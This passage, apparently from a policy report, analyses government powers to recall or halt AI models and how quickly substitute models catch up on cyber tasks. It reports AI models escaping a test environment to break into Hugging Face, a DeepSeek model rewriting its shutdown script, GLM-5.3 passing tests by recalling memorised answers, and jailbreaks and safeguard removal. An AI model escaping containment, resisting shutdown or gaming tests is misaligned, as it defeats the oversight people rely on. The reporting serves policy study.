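A framework to put the order into practice followed in August, but the administration did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) was still asking in mid-October which models it covered, who had access to the text, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner nevertheless calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) similarly describe a Senate bill that would require approval before launch as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does.

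A voluntary review can still work like a licence if declining it is risky enough. Every developer saw in June what a letter from Commerce could do to a competitor. An executive who thinks another letter is likely will probably wait for the government's assessment, even if the order makes waiting optional. The framework's secrecy makes this worse for smaller companies, which may not be able to find out whether the framework covers their models.

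Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a company's caution is voluntary. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in stages, which a developer has good reason to do without being asked, because it can watch how a few customers use a model before millions do. Officials might want a staged launch for the same reason. If they get one by asking, the public sees an ordinary product launch, and nobody has to show that the restriction was lawful or decide when it ends.

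### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would require covered companies to report incidents and build the capacity to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Its recall power would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control.

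Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order to use it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would determine much of the bill's scope by setting rules on which companies, models and incidents it covers. Unless the bill provides otherwise, a company could challenge an order under the general law on court review of federal agencies.

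In September, Senator John Kennedy was preparing a separate kill switch bill. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect it or two other AI bills to advance.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed recall power is in the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

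The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending".

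The Amazon finding would have been hard to fit into this definition. Commerce would have had to explain how the jailbreak put $1 billion of property at risk in a single incident, probably by arguing that worse jailbreaks would soon follow. The July text gives the Secretary some room to act on that kind of concern, because a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to allow it.

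A provisional order would expire after 45 days, which is longer than the whole Anthropic episode lasted. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for ending it. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to the federal courts in Washington. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

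Export law gives a company much less room to challenge a decision. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the general statute on court review of agencies, so a company or customer that objects can argue mainly that Commerce exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution. A wilful breach can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

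The July bill would also have made these emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, Commerce could not have based its letter on fear of a catastrophic cyberattack. It might still have sent one by arguing that diversion to foreign military intelligence was a separate ground.

The definition is unclear about whether help with a weapon counts when a competitor's model offers the same help. Help counts only if it is "not publicly available", so a rival model that anyone can use might defeat the Secretary's finding. But the bill separately excludes information that people can get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (roughly, a general-purpose AI model). Those words would have little purpose if other AI models already counted as public sources. If they don't count,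 the Secretary could halt one company's model for giving help that its competitors' models also give.

Trahan released a summary of a revised version of the July bill on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service, with the full text to follow. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues say it would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. The July bill would have overridden closely related state safety laws, and Representative Scott Peters praised it in a release from Obernolte's office for avoiding a state-by-state patchwork. The revision leaves stronger state laws in place. The time limits, fines and definitions in the July text may also change.

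### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before launching an advanced model. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, it would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and have private bodies, called independent verification organisations, assess developers' work.

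The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a launch that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, could also require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set limits.

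Most of the SAFE draft would take effect only after 18 months, but the Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. For more than a year, the law would be largely a recall power, and officials would have to use it without the standards and embedded testers meant to inform their decisions. Hashim and colleagues, who consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, call the delay its biggest problem. Their comparison lists no fine for disobeying an order under MONITOR or SAFE, and no special route of appeal.

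All three bills differ on state law from a Senate draft of three months earlier. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would have overridden state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

### California's shutdown proposals

In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which told state agencies to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms for frontier models by 16 November. Mills (2026), in *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*, describes the order as filling a gap left by federal inaction. Newsom released wide-ranging recommendations on 18 November, and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) singled out the kill switch. The proposals would let the state itself order an emergency shutdown and would require outside oversight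 of large developers, according to Saxena (2026), in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

California lawmakers introduced a package of bills on 7 December. It includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and would "ensure emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI", according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A developer's shutdown plan gives the state no power to order a shutdown unless a law separately grants it. Whether California gets the authority that the November proposals describe will depend on the details of the bills.

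Congress could also take that authority away. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would override for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the draft could conflict with parts of the California package.

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

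| Power | Status | Who decides | Trigger | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence by "is informed" letter | Law, but its use for hosted models is disputed | Bureau of Industry and Security | Unacceptable risk of foreign military-intelligence use | Exports, which Commerce takes to include foreign persons' use |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Law | European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | Supply of the model in the EU |
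| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | The developer, by agreeing to a review | A planned launch | Nothing by itself |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | DHS | Emergencies such as loss of control | Operation of a covered model |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill, since revised | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, deployment and internal use |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | New regulator in Commerce | A planned launch | Launch without approval |
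| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger or an emergency | Launch, with emergency halts |
| California's November proposals | Proposal | The state | An emergency | Models the state considers dangerous |

The maximum penalties can reach similar sums. For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the EU's maximum of 3 per cent is $1.5 billion. Penalties at the Kill Switch Act's daily maximum would reach that sum after 75 days of noncompliance, and those for a single continuing violation of the July FRONTIER text could reach it after 150 days.

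### A retrained version under a new name

The June letter identified its targets by name, which was enough for an order that lasted 18 days. If an order against Fable 5 had lasted six months, Anthropic could have trained the same weights a little further in the third month and released the result under another name. An order that names only the original product might not cover the new model.

Identifying the model by its exact weights would be worse. Further training changes a model's weights, even if it is meant to make the model safer, whereas a car keeps its identification number after a repair. An order could instead cover every model derived from the named weights. It would then apply to the renamed version and to any version the developer had fixed, so it would need a procedure for exempting repaired models. The July FRONTIER text provides one by requiring each order to state the conditions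 for ending it.

Officials could also write a recall order that describes a capability they consider dangerous, and have testers decide which models have it. Such an order would also cover other companies' models, but it would require tests that are fast enough for an emergency and reliable enough to withstand a court challenge.

The FRONTIER Act covers frontier models, which it defines as those whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (individual arithmetic steps), including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Retraining a covered model therefore cannot bring it below the threshold. But the Secretary makes a finding about a particular model, so a retrained version might need another finding unless the original order was written to include models derived from it.

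A more serious weakness is that a model with the capability an order was meant to stop may eventually need fewer operations than the threshold of 10²⁶, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Under the July text, officials must take such gains into account when they review the threshold, but they can only raise it.

The EU is better placed to recall a model that has been retrained. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, anything a provider does to a model after its first large training run is part of that model's lifecycle. If the Commission recalled Fable 5, a retrained version would probably still count as the recalled model, even under a new name.

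### A model that several cloud companies serve

Developers often sell a model through their own service and through two or three large cloud companies, which run copies in their own data centres. Every power described here is aimed mainly at the developer. Article 93 applies to "providers", and the July FRONTIER text lets the Secretary restrict "a frontier developer's" activities. A cloud company that only rents out the model did not train it, so the developer would have to get the company to stop offering it.

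If the contracts allow that and the developer can revoke access remotely, the order works almost as fast as it would on one company's servers. Otherwise, the developer could owe $20 million a day for a machine it does not control. The Kill Switch Act's technical shutdown requirement matters most here, because a company required to build a switch in advance would also have to make sure it worked in its partners' data centres. Checking this would require inspecting those data centres, which the EU's draft rules on access to hosting infrastructure would allow.

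An order could also name the cloud companies. Officials would then need to identify all of them, including any that served the model to a single large customer under a private arrangement.

### A model hosted abroad

A server's location matters a great deal under export law but very little under the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, making a model available means supplying it "for distribution or use on the Union market" in the course of business, whether or not the user pays (Springlex, *Article 93 Power to request measures*). A model on a server in Virginia is available in the EU if a company in Lyon can subscribe to it. The Commission could therefore ask an American provider to withdraw a model that had never left the United States.

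The request would end supply in the EU only. Customers in Boston would keep access to the model, and a user in Lyon might too by disguising their location. An order from the state of California would have the same limit. To comply, the provider would need to know only where its users were, which is easier to estimate than their nationality.

The American powers are weaker against a foreign company. If a Chinese developer trained a model in China and served it from Singapore, the model would generally never have been a US export, so a letter like the June one would have little to restrict. The July FRONTIER text is broader because it covers any developer operating in "interstate or foreign commerce". An order could lawfully name the Chinese company if it sold to Americans, but the government would struggle to collect $10 million a day from a company with no offices, bank accounts or staff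 in the United States. Officials could press American cloud companies and payment firms to cut the developer off, but would need some other legal power to force them. Even then, users outside the United States would notice no difference.

Article 54 of the EU AI Act partly addresses the problem of reaching foreign providers. It generally requires them to appoint a representative in the EU, which gives the Commission someone to contact. A provider that ignored requests passed on by its representative could still serve European users until someone blocked the traffic.

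### A model used only inside its developer

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent was a combination of two OpenAI models, one of which had not yet been launched. Roll Call quotes OpenAI as saying that the break-in happened during an internal evaluation that prompted the models to attempt advanced attacks, to measure their cyber capabilities. The models had got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems.

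An ordinary recall could not have prevented this, because the model had not launched and had no customers. Article 93 of the AI Act has the same limit, because its recall clause applies to models on the market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Executive Order 14409 ties its review to a coming launch, as does the MONITOR Act's approval requirement, according to Hashim and colleagues. Commerce could have used the deemed-export rule to keep OpenAI's foreign employees away from the model, but their American colleagues could have continued the same evaluation.

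Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, and the act lists loss of control as an emergency. Whether the act would have applied to a model in testing depends on rules that the cybersecurity agency would write. The July text of the FRONTIER Act explicitly covers internal use, and a model that escapes its developer's control to carry out a cyberattack fits two of the kinds of incident it defines. The Secretary would still have to find an impending risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the break-in may have fallen far short of that. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed in August to add language on containment, meaning measures that keep a model inside its test environment. Containment rules would apply before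 anything had gone wrong, so they suit this case better than an emergency order does.

An order that stopped all internal use could also keep the developer from finding out what had happened, since engineers need to run a model to test a repair. A sensible order would allow supervised tests on isolated machines. The July text permits this because it lets the Secretary restrict internal use without suspending it.

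Officials would also have to know that the model existed. The Amazon researchers could test Fable 5 because Anthropic was selling it, but outsiders cannot test a model that only its developer's staff can use. In July the public first heard of the break-in from the victim. The July FRONTIER text would require all frontier developers to report a loss of control, and large ones to report catastrophic risks from internal use. The largest developers, those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to give an independent verification organisation access to their records at any time. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. The SAFE draft would go further by having government evaluators test a model before the developer's staff began to use it.

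## Whether other models can do the same, and how soon

A recall's effect depends on the uplift it removes, meaning the harmful tasks that people could do with the recalled model but not with the models and tools still available. There are usually far fewer of these than tasks the model can do.

A substitute model is another available model that can do the task for which officials restricted the first one. The catch-up time is how long such a model takes to appear. Both depend on the task. In June, Mythos 5 had many substitutes for spotting a careless error in a payroll program, but very few for writing a working attack on a modern web browser.

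The answers also depend on who the user is. An intelligence agency can run a very large open-weight model on its own servers, but the model is too large for a teenager's gaming computer. Anyone can open an account with a hosted rival, but the rival has its own safeguards, so it can replace a jailbroken Fable 5 only for users who can get past those too.

### The Amazon findings on other models

On 30 June Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's findings that Fable 5 had identified. Anthropic also tested eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 from its smallest and cheapest line, on the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and all eight could produce it.

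If those results are right, taking Fable 5 offline left users able to do everything the Amazon researchers had got it to do, because Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and stayed on sale throughout. If Fable 5's classifiers had caught the researchers' prompts, they would have passed those prompts to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic ran these tests itself while it was negotiating over whether it could sell the product. It named the models but published no prompts, numbers of attempts or error rates. A flaw in a large body of code is hard to find mainly because there is so much code to read, so a prompt that includes the right file or hints at the type of flaw makes the task far easier. Anthropic's wording, that the models "could identify" the vulnerabilities, would fit tests with or without such help.

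The models may also have memorised the answers. On 12 June Anthropic had described the vulnerabilities as previously known, so accounts of them may have been in the training data. The AI security testing company Irregular ran into this problem in the autumn with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai). Irregular was testing whether the model could find flaws deliberately inserted into open-source code. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Cutting off internet access would not have prevented this, because the model had already memorised the code.

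Memory of published flaws could explain some of the agreement among Anthropic's eight models, which might do worse on a flaw nobody has written about. It could equally explain Fable 5's success, in which case the Amazon finding was weaker evidence of danger than it looked.

Katie Moussouris's opinion that the Amazon researchers had asked questions defenders ordinarily ask supports Anthropic, but it is a judgement about the requests, not a second set of tests. Anthropic also reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That report comes from the company being tested, and it covers how hard Fable 5 is to jailbreak, not what other models can do.

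Officials were worried about the skill behind the safeguards, which they did not see in other models on the market. Anthropic partly agrees. It describes Mythos 5 as more effective at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, and holds that Fable 5 offers nothing unique to an attacker because its safeguards are in the way. Both sides could therefore be right about substitutes. Anthropic was talking about the few things Amazon's prompts had extracted, and officials were talking about everything a better jailbreak might extract. (The severity scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic later proposed has the gain over existing tools as its first criterion.)

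The Commerce Department relented, apparently without settling whether other models can do the same. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Lutnick, in his letter of 26 June, credited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work on standards for security assessments.

### What Mythos-class models could do that others could not

The best public evidence of a real gap concerns Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic announced in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports results on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

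The institute had also built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, a newer version finished in six of ten attempts. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it also finished three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulation focused on industrial systems that the earlier version had failed to complete.

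These networks are easier targets than real ones because nobody was defending them and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended businesses once given access to their networks, but could not say how it would do against well-defended ones. Every model in the comparison had the same advantages, however, so the gap between Mythos Preview and the others is harder to dismiss than the scores themselves.

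UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, among the largest jumps in cyber ability the institute has observed. The newer Mythos version still outperformed GPT-5.5, but the June order did not cover GPT-5.5. By the summer, four closed models on public sale had finished The Last Ones, and the best of them did it in six or seven attempts out of ten, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets the same models with the safeguards on.

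The closest substitute for Mythos 5 was probably Mythos Preview, which the order did not name. The Glasswing partners appear to have lost Mythos 5 for two weeks but kept a model of the same class.

### Open-weight models after the order

Open-weight models are substitutes that no order can switch off, but in June they were well behind. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, launched that month, reached step 11 of The Last Ones on average. But while Fable 5 was still offline, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the software company Graphistry considered GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for "frontier-like" cybersecurity work. Hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak.

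Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5 became available again. UK AISI and CAISI found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. In their tests, it finished the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from making those attempts.

The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. The test gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each one into an attack. The early milestones include running the faulty code and making it crash. Later the model has to read and write memory that should be off limits. The last milestone is arbitrary code execution, meaning the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi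 K3 reached that milestone on none of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar results. Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and so needs data-centre hardware. It was the first open-weight model to complete one of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. On harder tasks, which involve looking for vulnerabilities in real software, it made progress but had no confirmed successes. Irregular thought that Kimi K3 lacked reliability over long operations more than it lacked basic security knowledge. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* suggests that distillation may partly explain the weak exploit scores.

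GLM-5.3 followed within a month. Z.ai announced it on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the delay and described Chinese open-weight models as closing in on American frontier models at this. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 refused nothing and completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) noted that it still trailed the leading models.

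In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the models they had been expecting since April had arrived. They found that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete exploits without human help, the ability that had set Mythos Preview apart. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic has a commercial reason to warn people about a free Chinese competitor, but twelve days earlier the independent testers at CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

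The research group Epoch AI then tried GLM-5.3 on Firefox. The code that fixes a Firefox security flaw can become public before users receive the update, and an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each, and that the attacks required only one click from the victim.

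Z.ai had promised to release the weights at the end of August, about eleven weeks after the June order and less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

### Estimates of the catch-up time

Researchers usually measure catch-up time by finding the first closed model that scored about as well as a given open-weight model, then counting the months between the two launches. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks. The tasks range from some that suit a data analyst with little security knowledge to eight that call for a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, launched in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, launched in February, a lag of four months. On another test, The Last Ones, it matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models launched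 in the first nine months of 2025.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, six to seven months behind the frontier on an Epoch AI index that combines cyber tests. For general AI ability, Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, also a Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind on tests from five domains. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones.

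| Source | Open-weight models | What the tests covered | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI | Best since January 2026 | General index | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Several | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
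| *How far behind are open models?* | Several | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |

The tests differ too much to show whether the gap between open-weight and frontier models is closing. UK AISI found that it had narrowed on cyber tasks, while Epoch AI's estimate for general capabilities rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. An official planning a recall over cyber risks could reasonably assume that open-weight models would catch up in about six months, though three or nine months would also be plausible.

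Hosted rival models catch up sooner. GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview. If officials fear attackers who can jailbreak any model on sale, the relevant catch-up time may be a few weeks.

### Why a benchmark lag can mislead

A six-month lag is an average over many tasks, but a recall usually concerns only a few of them. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 per cent, without ever completing a browser attack, because the benchmark gives credit for early milestones. Anyone who saw only the total could have thought the model was partway to building such attacks.

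GLM-5.3 was attacking Firefox a few months later. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the browsers differ and Epoch AI's researchers started from published fixes. Still, the open-weight models seem to have gone from failing at this kind of task to doing it for $1,000 while their measured lag hardly changed.

On Barry's index, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of about February, before Mythos Preview was known outside Anthropic's circle. Fasano and colleagues nevertheless found that it shared Mythos Preview's most alarming ability. Both findings can be true, because a model can acquire one dangerous skill early and remain mediocre at others.

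Developers can train on public benchmark questions, or on discussions of them, which raises a model's score without giving it the skill. That would explain why the lag is longer on private benchmarks. Irregular's finding about memorised code supports this explanation, but Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so it can distort the scores of both open and closed models.

Reliability matters more to an attacker whose target is monitored. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one attempt out of ten, and the best closed model on public sale did so in seven out of ten. If attempts were independent and had those odds, an attacker would need 22 attempts with Kimi K3 for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, and two with the closed model. The extra 20 attempts take only time and computing if nobody is watching the network, but an attacker who fails once against a bank with a security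 team may not get another attempt.

Open-weight models are often cheaper to run. UK AISI estimated that a full-length run on a simulated network cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one run with Opus 4.6, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model. The extra runs help only if the model sometimes succeeds, not if it always gets stuck at the same step. The institute also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models' abilities, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

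The most serious problem is that the usual method measures how long ago closed models reached the level that open-weight models have reached now. A government considering a recall needs to know how long open-weight models will take to match a newly released model. That could take longer than the historical average if the new model is an unusually large advance, and UK AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 has since repeated at least part of the Mythos Preview jump, in under five months.

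Even if other models stay the same number of months behind, the gap in capability can also grow. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that UK AISI cut its estimate of how long cyber capabilities take to double from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February. At the newer rate, a model six months ahead can do about 2.4 times as much by the institute's measure, up from about 1.7 times at the earlier rate. A recall that delays attackers' access by six months would then deny them a larger advantage.

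### Foreign availability in export law

Export lawyers have long called the problem of substitutes "foreign availability." If buyers abroad can get a comparable product from another country, an American control mostly hurts the American seller. Section 4817, the statute Lutnick cited in June, addresses this problem by requiring officials to weigh, among other factors, foreign development of the technology and a control's likely effect on its spread.

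Of the models Anthropic named in its tests, only Kimi K2.7 is foreign. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are American, so they don't show what foreign developers can build. They still affect whether a control would work, because withdrawing Fable 5 can hardly keep a skill from foreigners who can still use GPT-5.5 for the same purpose.

The outcome would have depended heavily on how officials described the technology. The case for control was weak if they meant finding flaws like those in the Amazon report, which Kimi K2.7 could already do. It was much stronger if they meant building complete browser exploits, which even Kimi K3 could not do on ExploitBench a month later. But GLM-5.3 would have undermined that stronger case by September, so a control that passed the test in June would have needed review before the autumn.

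The statute directs officials to consider these factors but does not specify how much weight to give each, so Commerce could acknowledge that a foreign substitute exists and impose the control anyway. The military-intelligence rule, the other basis for the June letter, depends instead on the risk of use or diversion, which a model can pose even when an equally good one is free to download.

### A worked example

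As a hypothetical example, suppose a government recalls a model that can help with 100 equally serious harmful tasks. If substitute models can already help with 90 of them, the recall blocks ten. If substitutes can help with only five, it blocks 95. Legitimate users lose the same product in both cases, so their loss per harmful task blocked is 9.5 times as large in the first case.

Suppose the substitutes make no progress for six months and then learn all the remaining tasks at once. The benefit can be counted in task-months, where one task-month is one harmful task kept out of reach for one month.

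| Length of the recall | Substitutes start with 90 tasks | Substitutes start with 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 6 task-months | 57 task-months |
| Six months | 60 task-months | 570 task-months |
| One year | 60 task-months | 570 task-months |

The second half of a year-long recall achieves nothing, although it still burdens customers. If the substitutes improve steadily over the six months instead, the figures for the two longer recalls fall by half. Other developers may also have begun working towards Mythos-level skills when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, two months before the order. If so, only four of the six months were left at the time of the order, and the longer recalls are worth 40 or 380 task-months.

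Some harmful tasks are more serious than others. If the ten tasks that substitute models cannot do include taking over any computer that runs Chrome, a recall may be worth more in the first case than the number of tasks suggests.

Because Fable 5 has safeguards, recalling it prevents only those tasks that a jailbreak would unlock and substitutes could not do. Suppose the Amazon technique unlocked two of the 100 tasks and substitutes could do both, which is roughly Anthropic's position. The recall then prevented nothing that the technique had made possible. But if there was also a 10 per cent chance that someone would find a universal jailbreak during the recall and unlock all 100, the expected benefit was 9.5 tasks prevented with poor substitutes and one with good ones. A person who thinks a universal jailbreak is likely and substitutes are poor will favour the recall, and showing that Haiku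 4.5 can reproduce what Amazon found will do little to change their mind.

A six-month delay helps only if someone uses it. UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. An order that withdraws a model from everyone, as the June order did with Mythos 5 for its first two weeks, also takes it away from the people who would fix such vulnerabilities.

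## Weights that have been published or stolen

A recall works only if the people who receive the order control every copy of the model. No government can withdraw GLM-5.3, because Z.ai has published the weights and nobody knows how many copies exist. The same would be true of an American model whose weights had been published.

### Why a recall fails on downloaded weights

On 12 June every request to Fable 5 went to servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners, so one company could cut off every user in an evening. If Anthropic had published the weights at launch, three days earlier, it could only have responded to Lutnick's letter by deleting its own copy and closing the download page. Copies that others had already downloaded would have kept working, because a downloaded model doesn't need a connection to its developer.

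Three days is plenty of time to download a frontier model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A gigabit internet connection can download that in a little over six hours.

Running the model is harder. The weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that do the calculations. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would fill 15 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Compressing the weights to half a byte reduces this to eight chips but usually makes the model somewhat worse. The most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). Most individuals can't afford that, but a government, a large company or a criminal group that rents machines by the hour could.

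Officials keep some influence over published weights by controlling access to the chips that run them. On 15 November, without waiting for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop foreign users from evading American chip restrictions by renting advanced chips in third countries. But the rule builds on existing restrictions, so it does little to stop a fraudster in a country those restrictions do not cover.

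Safeguards are also much weaker once somebody else holds the weights. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in June by adding a classifier, but people who download a model can run it without one. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests comes with the weights, but they can train it away. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, notes that this sometimes takes only minutes. He describes a test in which a modified Chinese model answered Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI after Yoon told it that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus.

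*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that, in tests by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 per cent of the time with them. Anyone who runs the downloaded weights gets the model without those filters.

MacCarthy replies that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or distillation. He is right, but a provider that catches a customer fine-tuning its hosted model for attacks can close the account. If the customer has a copy of the weights on their own disk, nobody can cut off access that way.

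### What an order can still do after publication

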